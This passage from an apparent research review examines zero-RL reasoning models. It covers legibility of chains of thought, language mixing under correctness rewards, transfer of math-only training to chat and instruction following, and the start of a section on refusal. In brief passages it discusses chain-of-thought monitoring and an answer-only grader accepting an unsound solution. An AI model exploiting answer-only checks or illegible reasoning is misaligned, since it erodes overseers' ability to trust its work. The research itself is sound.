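Both hosts appear to have run the model at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision alone doesn't explain the gap. The most telling evidence is that accuracy was higher on Novita. It should have been lower if Novita had made the reasoning more readable at the expense of the model's ability. Most of the gibberish probably came from a fault in how Targon ran the model, not from something R1 had learned. Jose accepted the criticism and conceded that the paper doesn't give good evidence for some of its claims.

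It is unclear whether a model needs the illegible text to reach its answer. In Jose's original data, 42 of the 60 most illegible responses ended in a wrong answer. On questions where the average score was 7 or more, 78% of the answers were wrong, compared with 48% on the same questions in the rerun. nostalgebraist concludes that the gibberish wasn't helping. Jose replies that illegible text could still help a model, even if clear reasoning would have helped more. Jose had sampled 100 responses to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness, although on many individual questions accuracy rose or fell with legibility.

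nostalgebraist and Jose are partly discussing different comparisons. nostalgebraist claims that R1 would do better with legible reasoning, and Jose doesn't dispute that. A separate question is whether R1 would do worse if it stopped reasoning where the text turns illegible. One could test this by cutting the reasoning off there and making the model answer, but nostalgebraist did not try it.

AI judges also add some uncertainty. Jose had heard from others that the judge gave inflated scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow, which makes it harder to tell rambling from gibberish. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes limits to using AI judges to assess legibility. It reports trouble reproducing Jose's results for R1, and notes that people have observed illegible reasoning in OpenAI's models but that it is difficult to reproduce in open ones.

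All of these scores are for R1, not R1-Zero, which is their main limitation as evidence about zero RL. A low score may only mean that R1's fine-tuning on readable examples worked, so it is weak evidence of what R1-Zero would score.

### Whether readability improves with scale

The best evidence that zero RL can produce readable reasoning comes from Ring-2.5-1T-Zero. Tang and colleagues had an AI judge compare its reasoning on all 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026 with that of four leading open models: GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3.5-397B. For each problem, the judge picked the reasoning that was more coherent and more clearly expressed, with fewer flaws. Ring came out well ahead of all four. On the problems that all five models solved, it used an average of 6,368 tokens, less than half as many as the others.

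The model also organizes its reasoning under numbered headings, with separate ones for checking the result, when asked only to reason step by step. (It lapses into slang and comments on its own performance, too.) The 104-billion-parameter version needed a hand-designed reward to produce this structure. Tang and colleagues conclude that clear structure emerges with scale and doesn't have to be taught.

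The difference between the two sizes is evidence for this, but the conclusion goes too far. Tang and colleagues say that simply scaling up zero RL often leads to poor readability and redundant text, and they designed their training to prevent both. One of their measures was the round of fine-tuning on the model's own shortened answers, which introduced the team's preference for brevity. The comparison with the four open models doesn't separate the effect of this step from the effect of scale.

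The rewards may have encouraged clarity as well. The strict format rule prevented garbled endings. In later stages, the problems became too hard for a simple program to mark, so another language model compared each response with the reference answer. That model judged only correctness, but a clearly stated answer may have been easier to recognize as correct. The headings could also have come from pretraining, since numbered steps are common in textbooks and chatbot answers. Tang and colleagues likewise attribute the slang to pretraining text from internet forums.

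Tang and colleagues take the AI judge's verdict as confirmation that people find the reasoning easier to follow, but human readers might judge it differently. The verdict may also not extend to other kinds of problems, because competition mathematics suits numbered steps unusually well.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) points out that other models increasingly read chains of thought too, either to monitor the model that wrote them or to learn from it. Tang and colleagues tested whether models learn well from Ring by fine-tuning two smaller models on 100,000 of its solutions. The Qwen model scored 78.4, compared with 72.6 for the version DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples from R1. The Llama model scored 74.5, compared with 70.0 for DeepSeek's version. Ring's clearer steps may have helped, but Ring is also much better at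 mathematics than R1, which could account for the improvement on its own.

A solution with neat headings can still contain an unsound argument. In one of Ring's published examples, a bride stands at a church door while roses are drawn from a basket of ten red and ten white. She takes a step toward the church for each red rose and a step back for each white one, and the problem asks how likely she is to enter. Under the first heading, the solution assumes that she must get ten steps ahead, which would require the first ten roses all to be red, a chance of 1 in 184,756. Under a later heading, it instead uses a formula for the chance that she is ever ahead at all, and it ends by expressing confidence in the result, 10/11. That answer is correct if a single step takes her inside, so a program that checks only the final answer would mark the solution correct.

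## Why the model mixes languages

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, but doesn't say how often. DeepSeek trained V3-Base mostly on Chinese and English text and thinks this "might be the cause" when no reward favors keeping to one language.

This explains which two languages appear, but not why the model switches between them, since most documents keep to one language and a model that imitates them should usually do the same. It also doesn't show whether reinforcement learning makes switching more common.

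### Mixing in the reasoning and in the answer

A user who sees only the final answer may never notice that the model mixed languages in its chain of thought. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) examined the reasoning and the answer separately in R1, its distilled versions and several models from Alibaba and Google, using a program to identify the language of each line. The models mixed languages while reasoning but mostly answered in the language of the question. When the question was in English or Chinese, the reasoning mostly stayed in that language too. Questions in Arabic, French, Hindi and Japanese often led to reasoning partly in English, Chinese or both.

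Wang and colleagues attribute the lower level of language mixing in final answers to training that supervises or rewards the answer but does not constrain the reasoning. This explanation may not apply to R1-Zero, which they did not test. R1-Zero's reward does not depend on the language of the answer, and its answers were bare results with hardly any words to mix.

Harder questions led to more mixing. Wang and colleagues measured the degree of mixing by its entropy,

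H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of lines in language k. H is zero if every line is in the same language, and it grows as the lines spread more evenly over more languages. For the 70-billion-parameter distilled model, the average across languages was 0.11 in elementary mathematics, 0.32 in high-school mathematics and 0.39 in college mathematics. Some of this rise may be measurement error, since lines that are mostly symbols are hard to classify and harder mathematics probably has more of them. But mixing also mostly increased in logic puzzles as the number of characters went from two to eight, and those puzzles need few formulas.

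### How a reward for correctness can favor mixing

Suppose that R1-Zero gets a mathematics question in Chinese and writes 16 answers, all with the right tags. Of the 8 answers that switch to English partway through, 5 are correct, compared with 3 of the 8 that stay in Chinese. Half of the answers are correct, so the accuracy reward has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, and each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. The average advantage is (5 − 3)/8 = +0.25 for the mixed answers and (3 − 5)/8 = −0.25 for the Chinese-only answers.

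On balance, the update makes mixing more likely, whether the English helped the model or just accompanied a better method. A 5-to-3 result on one question could easily be luck, but such luck tends to cancel out over thousands of questions, so mixing should spread steadily only if it accompanies correct answers fairly often.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, looked for this pattern in successive checkpoints from a small model's GRPO training. Training started from the distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so this was not zero RL. They gave each checkpoint English questions from MATH-500 and compared mixed-language answers with answers in one language.

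| Training step | Share of answers that were mixed | Mean score, mixed | Mean score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |

Li and colleagues report that mixed answers consistently outscored the others within groups, so GRPO kept reinforcing them. That pattern holds up to step 800 but reverses at step 1,200. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so each row may be based on as few as 64 answers. If so, only nine answers at step 1,200 were in one language, and the reversal could be noise. By step 1,800 every answer was mixed, so GRPO had no unmixed answers left to reinforce, even if they would have scored better.

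When Li and colleagues gave the models the MATH-500 questions in Chinese, R1-Zero switched languages in 10.9% of its responses and R1 in 27.1%, even though DeepSeek had rewarded R1 for language consistency. The mixed responses averaged about two switches each for R1-Zero and about sixteen for R1. Neither model switched when the questions were in English.

Li and colleagues suggest that R1-Zero's figure may be low because they always took the most likely next token, whereas DeepSeek's training sampled tokens according to their probabilities, which lets in more unlikely words. A rate of about one response in nine also fits DeepSeek's word "occasionally". Still, if a reward for correctness always favored mixing, the habit should have been obvious after a training run as long as R1-Zero's.

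### Drift into the stronger language

An experiment that did start from a base model shows a much larger effect. In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO directly to Qwen2.5-3B-Base, in separate runs on English, Chinese and German questions. They measured how often the models kept to the language of the question on translated MATH-500 problems. The last column gives average accuracy across six languages.

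| Model | English questions | Chinese questions | German questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 99.4% | 91.4% | 94.5% | 30.9% |
| Trained on English | 99.9% | 89.0% | 96.2% | 55.7% |
| Trained on Chinese | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 61.3% |
| Trained on German | 99.7% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 61.4% |

After training on Chinese questions, the model no longer kept to Chinese, and training on German questions had the same effect on German. Training on English questions had little effect on the other languages, presumably because the model was already using its strongest language, so switching offered no benefit.

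Huang and colleagues suggest that German worked well because of its complex grammar and its distance from other languages. A simpler explanation is that both non-English runs taught the model to work largely in English, whatever the language of the question. All three trained models scored about 63% on English questions. On German questions, the English-trained model still replied in German and scored 50.9%, while the German-trained model did not reply in German and scored 60.7%.

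In one published example, a German-trained model is asked in German how much a club earned from a cake sale. Both its reasoning and its correct conclusion, that the profit is $78, are in English instead of German, though it keeps the German word for cookies ("Calculate the revenue from Kekse").

The same drift occurs in models that have already had chat tuning. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on grade-school problems in Ukrainian. The share of Ukrainian words in its reasoning fell from 82.9% to 0.3%, while its accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%. Accuracy rose sharply in the same 150 steps in which the model switched to English. When they trained the same model on Chinese or Japanese, which have much more text to learn from, at least 94% of its words stayed in the target language.

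Harder problems made the drift worse. After 2,000 steps on grade-school problems in Korean, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean. When the training also included harder problems, the share was 14.5%. This would be expected from selection by reward, because the model can often solve an easy problem in either language, so switching to English earns little extra reward, but using its stronger language matters more on a hard problem.

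These small models mostly replaced one language with another instead of alternating between two. V3-Base was trained on plenty of Chinese as well as English, so dropping either language would have helped R1-Zero less, which may be why it only mixed them occasionally.

### The language consistency reward

When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language:

R_language = (number of words in the target language) / (number of words in the chain of thought)

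DeepSeek adds this to the final reward. In the invented example, suppose that 70% of the words in each mixed answer are Chinese. The mixed answers then get 0.7 for language and the Chinese-only answers get 1.0. The average total is 5/8 + 0.7 = 1.325 for the mixed answers and 3/8 + 1.0 = 1.375 for the Chinese-only answers. Training now favors staying in Chinese, but only weakly. The standard deviation of the 16 totals is about 0.485, so the average advantage is about −0.05 for the mixed answers and +0.05 for the Chinese-only answers, a fifth of the earlier size.

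The reversal depends on how much English the mixed answers contain. They lose 0.3 for language and gain only 0.25 from their higher accuracy. If they were 90% Chinese, they would lose only 0.1, and training would still favor them. The reward therefore penalizes long passages in another language much more than stray words. Consistent with this, 27.1% of R1's responses to Chinese questions contained a switch, but only 0.38% of the text was in another language.

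DeepSeek tested the reward on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled model rather than a base model. Language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed comparably in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both cite the drop in coding performance as a sign that mixing languages may help reasoning. This is weak evidence because the drop was small, did not extend to mathematics and came from a distilled model.

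Accuracy fell much more in other experiments. Huang and colleagues made language consistency half of the reward and also instructed the model to keep to the language of the question. The German-trained model then replied in German 99.9% of the time, but its average accuracy fell from 61.4% to 52.0%. The instruction alone barely changed its accuracy (60.5%), because the model still never kept to German. For the Chinese-trained model, the instruction alone was enough to bring back replies in Chinese, and accuracy fell from 61.3% to 53.7%.

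The size of the reward matters too. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, trained models built from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B on questions in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. With a reward for correctness alone, both models stopped keeping to any of the five languages. Zhang and colleagues then tried two remedies:

- The soft reward gave 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right language. The smaller model stayed at 0% consistency in all five languages. The larger one reached at least 90% in four of them but stayed at 0% in Korean.
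- The strict reward gave −1 to any response whose reasoning or answer was not entirely in the language of the question, even if the result was correct. Consistency rose to about 99% in both models.

The table shows how the language reward affected accuracy in each experiment. For Zhang and colleagues, it gives the result for the strict reward on the smaller model.

| Experiment | Starting model | Effect on accuracy |
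|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, distilled | Comparable in mathematics, slightly lower in coding |
| Huang and colleagues, German | Qwen2.5-3B-Base, a base model | 61.4% to 52.0% |
| *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, Ukrainian | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, chat-tuned | A modest drop |
| Zhang and colleagues, five languages | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, distilled | 50.0% to 31.7% |

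Competition between the two rewards probably doesn't explain a lasting loss, because the language reward cancels out once all 16 answers are in the right language, just as the format reward does when every answer uses the tags. The remaining explanation is that reasoning in a weaker language is harder.

More training can reduce that difficulty. Zhang and colleagues added a reward for matching the intermediate results of the model's own English reasoning. After two rounds, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 61.8% in the five languages, while the version trained for correctness alone, which replied in English, averaged 65.9%. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning in Greek, cites an experiment on a small model in which a consistency reward restored the language without lowering accuracy.

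Another option is to multiply the rewards instead of adding them, as in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), so that a wrong answer gets no reward for being in the right language. In the invented example, though, multiplying by the share of words in the right language would still reward mixing more, because the mixed answers would average 5/8 × 0.7 = 0.44 and the others 0.375. The Cantonese project's 30-billion-parameter model, which had already been tuned, did learn to reason in Cantonese, and its benchmark average ended within 1.20 points of an earlier version that didn't.

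### Whether mixing helps the model reason

Li and colleagues argue that mixing languages is a useful strategy and not just a by-product of bilingual training data. They tested this on QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba that switched languages in 77.4% of its responses to Chinese questions. When they blocked all English words, its accuracy on MATH-500 in Chinese fell by 5.6 points. They acknowledge that part of the drop may come from the blocking itself, which forces the model away from the wording it would otherwise produce. The same restriction raised accuracy on fill-in questions from China's college entrance examination.

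They also compared responses with and without a language switch at the same point. The examination questions gave 2,670 such points, including some where the model switched by itself and some where they forced it to. About 76% of the switches didn't affect whether the answer was correct, about 14% turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 10% turned a right answer into a wrong one. They also trained a small network to predict which switches would help. Using it raised accuracy by 2.9 points on these questions and by 1.6 points on MATH-500.

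Some of the switches seem to happen because they save tokens. For instance, the model would write "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese sentence, which takes one token, while either Chinese equivalent takes two. In other cases, the model changed language completely after getting stuck, and often still failed to solve the problem.

Access to a language the model handles well seems to matter more than alternating between languages. Wang and colleagues restricted the distilled R1 models to particular scripts while they reasoned about logic puzzles. Making them use the Latin alphabet for Hindi questions raised accuracy by 44% to 115%, but allowing both Latin and Chinese characters worked no better than allowing just one. On English and Chinese questions, the models did about as well when restricted to the question's script as when unrestricted. This differs from the result for QwQ, perhaps because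 logic puzzles need less of the technical vocabulary that QwQ tended to write in English.

*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) found a similar pattern across more than 80,000 pieces of reasoning. Correct answers were associated with reasoning mainly in English and with switches that used the right words, while frequent switching was associated with wrong answers. But a more even mix of languages was also associated with correct answers, so the benefit may not come only from using more English. These correlations can't show that changing languages caused better answers.

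Evidence from the distilled R1 models suggests that mixing can also increase without any reward for correctness. These models learned only by imitation, from examples that DeepSeek had filtered to remove mixed-language reasoning, but Wang and colleagues found more mixing in them than in the models they were trained from. For the 70-billion-parameter model, average entropy on the puzzles rose from 0.07 to 0.23. The likely reason is that the examples were mostly in Chinese and English, which strengthened those languages relative to the rest.

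The two explanations are compatible. Pretraining determines which languages a model reasons in best, and a reward for correctness then favors those languages when the difference is large enough to affect the answer. Switching to English clearly helps a small Qwen model answer German questions, but there is much weaker reason to think that mixing helps R1-Zero, which mixes the two languages its base model knew best. Training reinforces the whole of a correct Chinese solution, including any harmless English phrase, so occasional mixing could persist without helping. Sampling many answers to the same Chinese questions from R1-Zero, at the temperature DeepSeek used in training, would show whether its mixed answers are correct more often than its unmixed ones.

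## Whether training on math alone makes a model helpful

A reward for correct answers does little to discourage unclear writing and language mixing, but it may make a model somewhat more helpful. To solve a math problem, a model has to read a request, work on it, give an answer and stop. An assistant has to do the same when asked for an email or a recipe. Training on math alone includes no such requests, so any improvement on them has to carry over from math.

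### What the benchmarks measure

Most of the evidence comes from four benchmarks:

- IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, has 541 prompts with constraints such as "do not use commas". It doesn't assess whether the reply is otherwise any good.
- WildBench has 1,024 prompts from real users. An AI judge uses a checklist for each prompt to compare the reply with one from GPT-4. Scores run from −100 (much worse) through 0 (similar) to 100 (much better).
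- AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts. The score is the percentage of replies that an AI judge prefers to GPT-4 Turbo's, after a correction for length.
- ArenaHard has 500 difficult user queries, many of them about mathematics or coding. An AI judge again compares each reply with a reference. Scores on its two versions, v0.1 and v2, are not comparable.

IFEval therefore tests obedience in a narrow sense, and the other three test whether a judge likes the reply as a whole.

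### IFEval before and after 8,000 problems

Zeng and colleagues ran IFEval on all ten SimpleRL-Zoo models before and after training. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model passed under strict scoring.

| Base model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 13.5 | 21.8 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 25.1 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.5 | 16.3 | 4.8 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 17.4 | 23.5 | 6.1 |
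| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.6 | 14.4 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.2 | 20.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.3 | 25.9 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.1 | 17.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.9 | 29.4 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24.6 | 31.2 | 6.6 |

Every model improved. The four non-Qwen models gained about 7 points on average and the six Qwen models about 5, so the effect doesn't depend on anything specific to Qwen's pretraining.

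The scores are still poor after training, with Llama-3.1-8B failing three prompts out of four. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) reports IFEval scores of 75.6 for the chat-tuned version of the same model and 71.5 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training on math closed about 15% of the gap to those scores for Llama and 9% for Qwen. These shares are rough because the two teams may have scored IFEval differently.

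Some of the improvement may have little to do with following instructions. In the same set of tests, Mistral-Small-24B rose from 31.7 to 78.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores about 25. Training on math problems can't have taught the model law or history, so the model must have learned most of the answers earlier but failed to give them in a form the scoring program could read. A model with that fault will also fail many IFEval prompts, for instance by exceeding a word limit.

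A response can satisfy an IFEval instruction, such as avoiding commas, without making sense. Mistral-7B had the second-largest gain on IFEval, yet Zeng and colleagues found that its responses during training included gibberish in several languages.

Training on math alone barely improves instruction following in a base model that already follows instructions. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to Qwen3-14B-Base in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, using about 47,000 mathematics problems and a reward for correctness. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 60.4 to 87.8. Its IFEval score, which started close to the level of the chat-tuned models above, rose only from 69.2 to 70.0.

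Huan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reinforcement learning on mathematics transfers to tasks that need little reasoning. They measure this with a Transferability Index:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics tests)

For the four tests that need little reasoning, the relative gains average 52%, compared with 176% in mathematics, so the index is about 29. But nearly nine tenths of the index comes from one test, CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage. The CoQA score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a relative gain of 182%, compared with 1.2% on IFEval. A score of 10 is so low for a model of this size that the base model may often have failed to reply in the expected form. The index is fair evidence that mathematics training did no harm, but weak evidence that it taught the model to follow instructions.

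### Scores on open-ended chat

The results are quite different on the chat benchmarks. Bhaskar and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, the SimpleRL-Zoo model trained from it on math alone, and Alibaba's chat-tuned version. They also used a creative-writing test in which an AI judge scores story chapters from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Base | Math only | Chat-tuned | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
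| WildBench | −65.8 | 4.9 | 22.2 | 80% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 4.5 | 35.4 | 37.1 | 95% |
| ArenaHard v2 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 10.0 | 81% |
| Creative writing | 39.1 | 53.2 | 49.8 | All of it |

The paper does not report the ratios in the last column, which are calculated from its tables. Each ratio is the improvement from mathematics training divided by the difference between the base and chat-tuned models. On WildBench, for example, it is 70.7/88.0.

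Bhaskar and colleagues stress that reasoning learned from checkable problems doesn't generalize well to open-ended tasks, and they point out that math-trained models score below ordinary chat-tuned ones on WildBench. They wanted to build better chat models, and the ones they trained with a preference reward did score higher. But the improvement over the base model matters more for understanding where helpfulness comes from. Training on eight thousand math problems moved the average WildBench verdict from worse than GPT-4's reply to about level with it.

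The base scores may be too low, however, which would exaggerate the share of the gap closed. Bhaskar and colleagues gave the base model a prompt that described a conversation between User and Assistant and asked for the reply inside tags. This resembles the R1 template, which badly lowered the mathematics scores of Qwen's math models. A version that also asked the model to plan first gave nearly the same results (−68.4 and 4.4 on the first two benchmarks), but it used similar wording and tags. A plainer prompt might have narrowed the gap before any training.

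Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran a more controlled test. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 competition problems, using PPO and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 4.3 to 29.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 26.5 to 64.2 on ArenaHard v0.1. The larger one rose from 14.2 to 35.6 and from 45.6 to 69.0. (R1-Zero's 24.7 on AlpacaEval is in the same range, though the judges differ.)

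The size of these gains depends heavily on the judge. Yin and colleagues used Qwen2-72B-Instruct for the main results, then had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge some of the same models. With Gemini as judge, the smaller math-trained model's score fell from 29.9 to 8.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 64.2 to 32.8 on ArenaHard. Gemini didn't judge the base model, but the model's AlpacaEval 2 gain under Gemini can't be more than its final score of 8.9, compared with a gain of 25.6 points under Qwen.

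### How narrow training can lead to broad instruction following

It is surprising that training on math improves a model's stories, but research on supervised fine-tuning offers a possible explanation. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on one narrow task at a time, such as writing a poem for a given title. An AI judge then compared each model's replies to ordinary requests from AlpacaEval with those of the same base model fine-tuned on LIMA, a set of 1,030 varied instructions and responses. A 50% win rate would mean the two were equally good.

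| Training examples | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 374 requests for Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on every task except chess produced fairly general instruction following, and mathematics worked best. When asked how the US states got their names, the chess model wrote out a chess game, while the others mostly tried to answer. The mathematics model tended to end replies on any subject with four hash signs and a number, a format from its training data.

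These win rates may be slightly too high. Hewitt and colleagues chose how long to train each model by checking its replies to a separate set of general instructions, so they picked the versions that followed such instructions best.

Their explanation is that a base model can already match replies to requests but rarely writes a reply. They tested this in three steps.

The first test measured how often a model gives a higher probability to an instruction's own response than to a response from another instruction. Base Llama did so in 80.4% of cases and the instruction-tuned version in 77.4%, so tuning had not improved the model's ability to match responses to instructions.

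Next, they fine-tuned the models on LIMA's responses without the instructions. These models still won about 43% of comparisons against models trained on both instructions and responses.

Finally, they left Llama's weights alone and adjusted its predictions with three handwritten rules. For each possible next token w after the text x, they computed

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

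where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rules did the following:

- Make the end-of-text token steadily more likely as the reply gets longer.
- Change the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts throughout. Among those they lowered were "I" and "should", which the base model often used to begin mistaken refusals.
- Make any token that the reply has already used less likely.

With all three rules, the untrained model won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as Llama won after the best narrow fine-tuning. Without the rule about ending, it won 10.4%, the largest drop from removing any one rule. None of the rules contains information about emails, recipes or US states.

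### Why results from imitation may not carry over

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on complete, well-formed responses that end where they should. Zero RL provides no such examples, so imitating responses to a narrow task could teach a model general habits that a reward on the same task would not.

Training by imitation also changes a model much more than training by reward. Huan and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-14B-Base to imitate solutions to the same mathematics problems and compared them with the version trained by reward. On IFEval prompts, the KL divergence, a measure of how far a model's predictions differ from the base model's, was 0.283 for one imitation model and 0.019 for the reward-trained model. In one example, the models had to write a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets. The reward-trained model's reply contained 14 tokens that the base model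 would have ranked differently, compared with 158 in the reply from a model that had imitated long chains of thought, including many instances of "Wait".

Newer imitation results disagree with those of Hewitt and colleagues. Fine-tuning on mathematics solutions cut Qwen3-14B-Base's IFEval score from 69.2 to about 42, whether or not the solutions contained long reasoning. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate 5,000 mathematics solutions and found almost no change in its AlpacaEval 2 chat score, which went from 4.3 to 5.2. That comparison is weak, since fine-tuning the same model on 5,000 chat conversations lowered its chat scores. Part of the difference from the earlier results may be that the older models could barely reply before fine-tuning, so they had little ability to lose.

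The experiment with handwritten rules is more relevant to zero RL than the fine-tuning results because it involves no imitation. It shows that a small, crude change to a model's predictions can be enough to make it respond to general requests. Reinforcement learning on mathematics could plausibly make similar changes, especially by teaching the model to end its replies.

### Stopping, inherited data or real transfer

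Mathematics training could make a model more helpful in three main ways. It may teach the model to give an answer in an acceptable form and then stop, bring out behavior the model already learned from instruction data in pretraining, or improve reasoning in a way that helps with other requests.

Yin and colleagues' training discouraged the model from continuing after it had answered, because their program graded the last boxed answer in each response. If the model solved a problem correctly, then invented a second problem and boxed an answer to that, the program would grade the second answer, and the response would probably get no reward. In the Ring experiment, by contrast, garbled text after the answer had no effect on the score.

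The habit carried over to chat. On ArenaHard, 25.6% of the base model's replies reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training. The median reply grew from 613 tokens to 734, so the average fell from 1,444 to 861 mainly because fewer replies reached the limit.

The base model scored 26.5 and the trained model 64.2. By a rough calculation, better stopping can account for a good part of that gain, but not all of it. If every reply that hit the limit lost its comparison, and the newly finished replies were only as good as those that had finished before, better stopping would raise the base model's score to about 34 with all verdicts counted equally. ArenaHard gives lopsided verdicts three times the weight of narrow ones, and on the assumptions most favorable to this explanation, the score would reach about 49.

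The timing suggests that the model was also learning other aspects of form. After one pass through the problems, it had made about half of its eventual gain on MATH-500, but its AlpacaEval 2 score was 3.0, slightly below the base model's, and its score on HumanEval, a programming test, had fallen from 58.5 to 7.3. After five passes, it scored 27.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 81.1 on HumanEval, and ten more passes added little. A model is unlikely to lose its programming ability and then regain more than it had just from training on math. Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly each model learned the response format, and the AlpacaEval 2 score rose over the same period.

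If training on mathematics mainly teaches a model how to reply, it should do little for a model that has already learned this. Two studies fit that prediction. Yin and colleagues gave the same training to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat-tuned model, and its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 20.8 to 23.3 and its ArenaHard score from 26.0 to 27.2. Bhaskar and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 6,000 examples of general responses, then trained it on mathematics alone. Its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 26.8 to 25.3, and its WildBench score rose slightly, from −10.6 to −7.4. The scores of a second version, fine-tuned to reason before replying, also changed little.

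Both models are Llamas, though, and they also improved less in mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 3.2 points on MATH-500, so it had little new reasoning to transfer. A chat-tuned Qwen model that made large gains in mathematics and none in chat would be stronger evidence.

Instruction data in pretraining is harder to rule out. The large chat gains all come from Qwen base models, which had probably seen such data. Llama and Mistral improved on IFEval too, and the OLMo model in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments came from a developer that had not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining. So a model can learn to reply from narrow training without instruction data being deliberately added to its pretraining. But neither Yin and colleagues nor Bhaskar and colleagues ran the chat benchmarks on a Llama or Mistral base model trained by reward on mathematics alone. The SimpleRL-Zoo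 versions already exist, so this test would be easy to run. For now, the figures of 80% and 95% apply only to Qwen and may not hold for zero RL in general.

Both explanations could be true, because math training may make a model more reliable at writing the kind of reply it learned in pretraining. Qwen3-14B-Base may already have written such replies reliably before reinforcement learning, which would explain why its IFEval score barely changed.

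There is also some sign of real transfer. Yin and colleagues sorted the 4-billion-parameter model's mistakes on MATH-500 into formatting errors and reasoning errors. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of problems to 19.6%, while formatting errors fell only from 1.8% to 0.6%. Better reasoning should help with the many ArenaHard queries about mathematics and code. It is less likely to explain why the math-only Qwen model beat even the chat-tuned one on the creative-writing test.

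Much of the apparent transfer to programming may be skill the base model already had but did not produce in a usable format. The HumanEval score rose from 58.5 to 82.9 although the training problems contained almost no code, but programming scores are very sensitive to format. The 8-billion-parameter base model often wrote the characters for a line break instead of an actual line break, and correcting this in the scoring raised its result on MBPP, another programming test, from 9.8 to 43.1.

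Whatever the mix, the improvement in chat levels off early, and more problems of the same type don't seem to help. Yin and colleagues also tested General-Reasoner-4B, which was trained from the same base on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, covering many subjects. It scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on ArenaHard, almost the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. Changing the reward also made little difference when the prompts were mathematics problems, which give a reply few ways to be helpful other than being right. With a preference reward on the same 5,000 problems, the scores were 34.3 and 65.8.

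## Whether refusal of harmful requests appears without safety training

A model that gets better at answering ordinary requests may also get better at answering harmful ones. R1-Zero's training problems contained no harmful requests, so refusals were never rewarded. If a zero-RL model refuses to help with a crime, it must have learned to do so in pretraining or as a side effect of training on something else.

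### Recognizing harm, declining and being unable to answer

A harmful request can go without a useful answer for different reasons, so it helps to separate three things:

- Recognition. The model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests, whatever it goes on to write.
- Declining. The model could answer but writes a refusal.
- Inability. The model lacks the knowledge, misreads the request or writes nonsense.

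Only declining is an assistant norm. Inability also prevents harm, but it offers no protection once training makes the model more capable.

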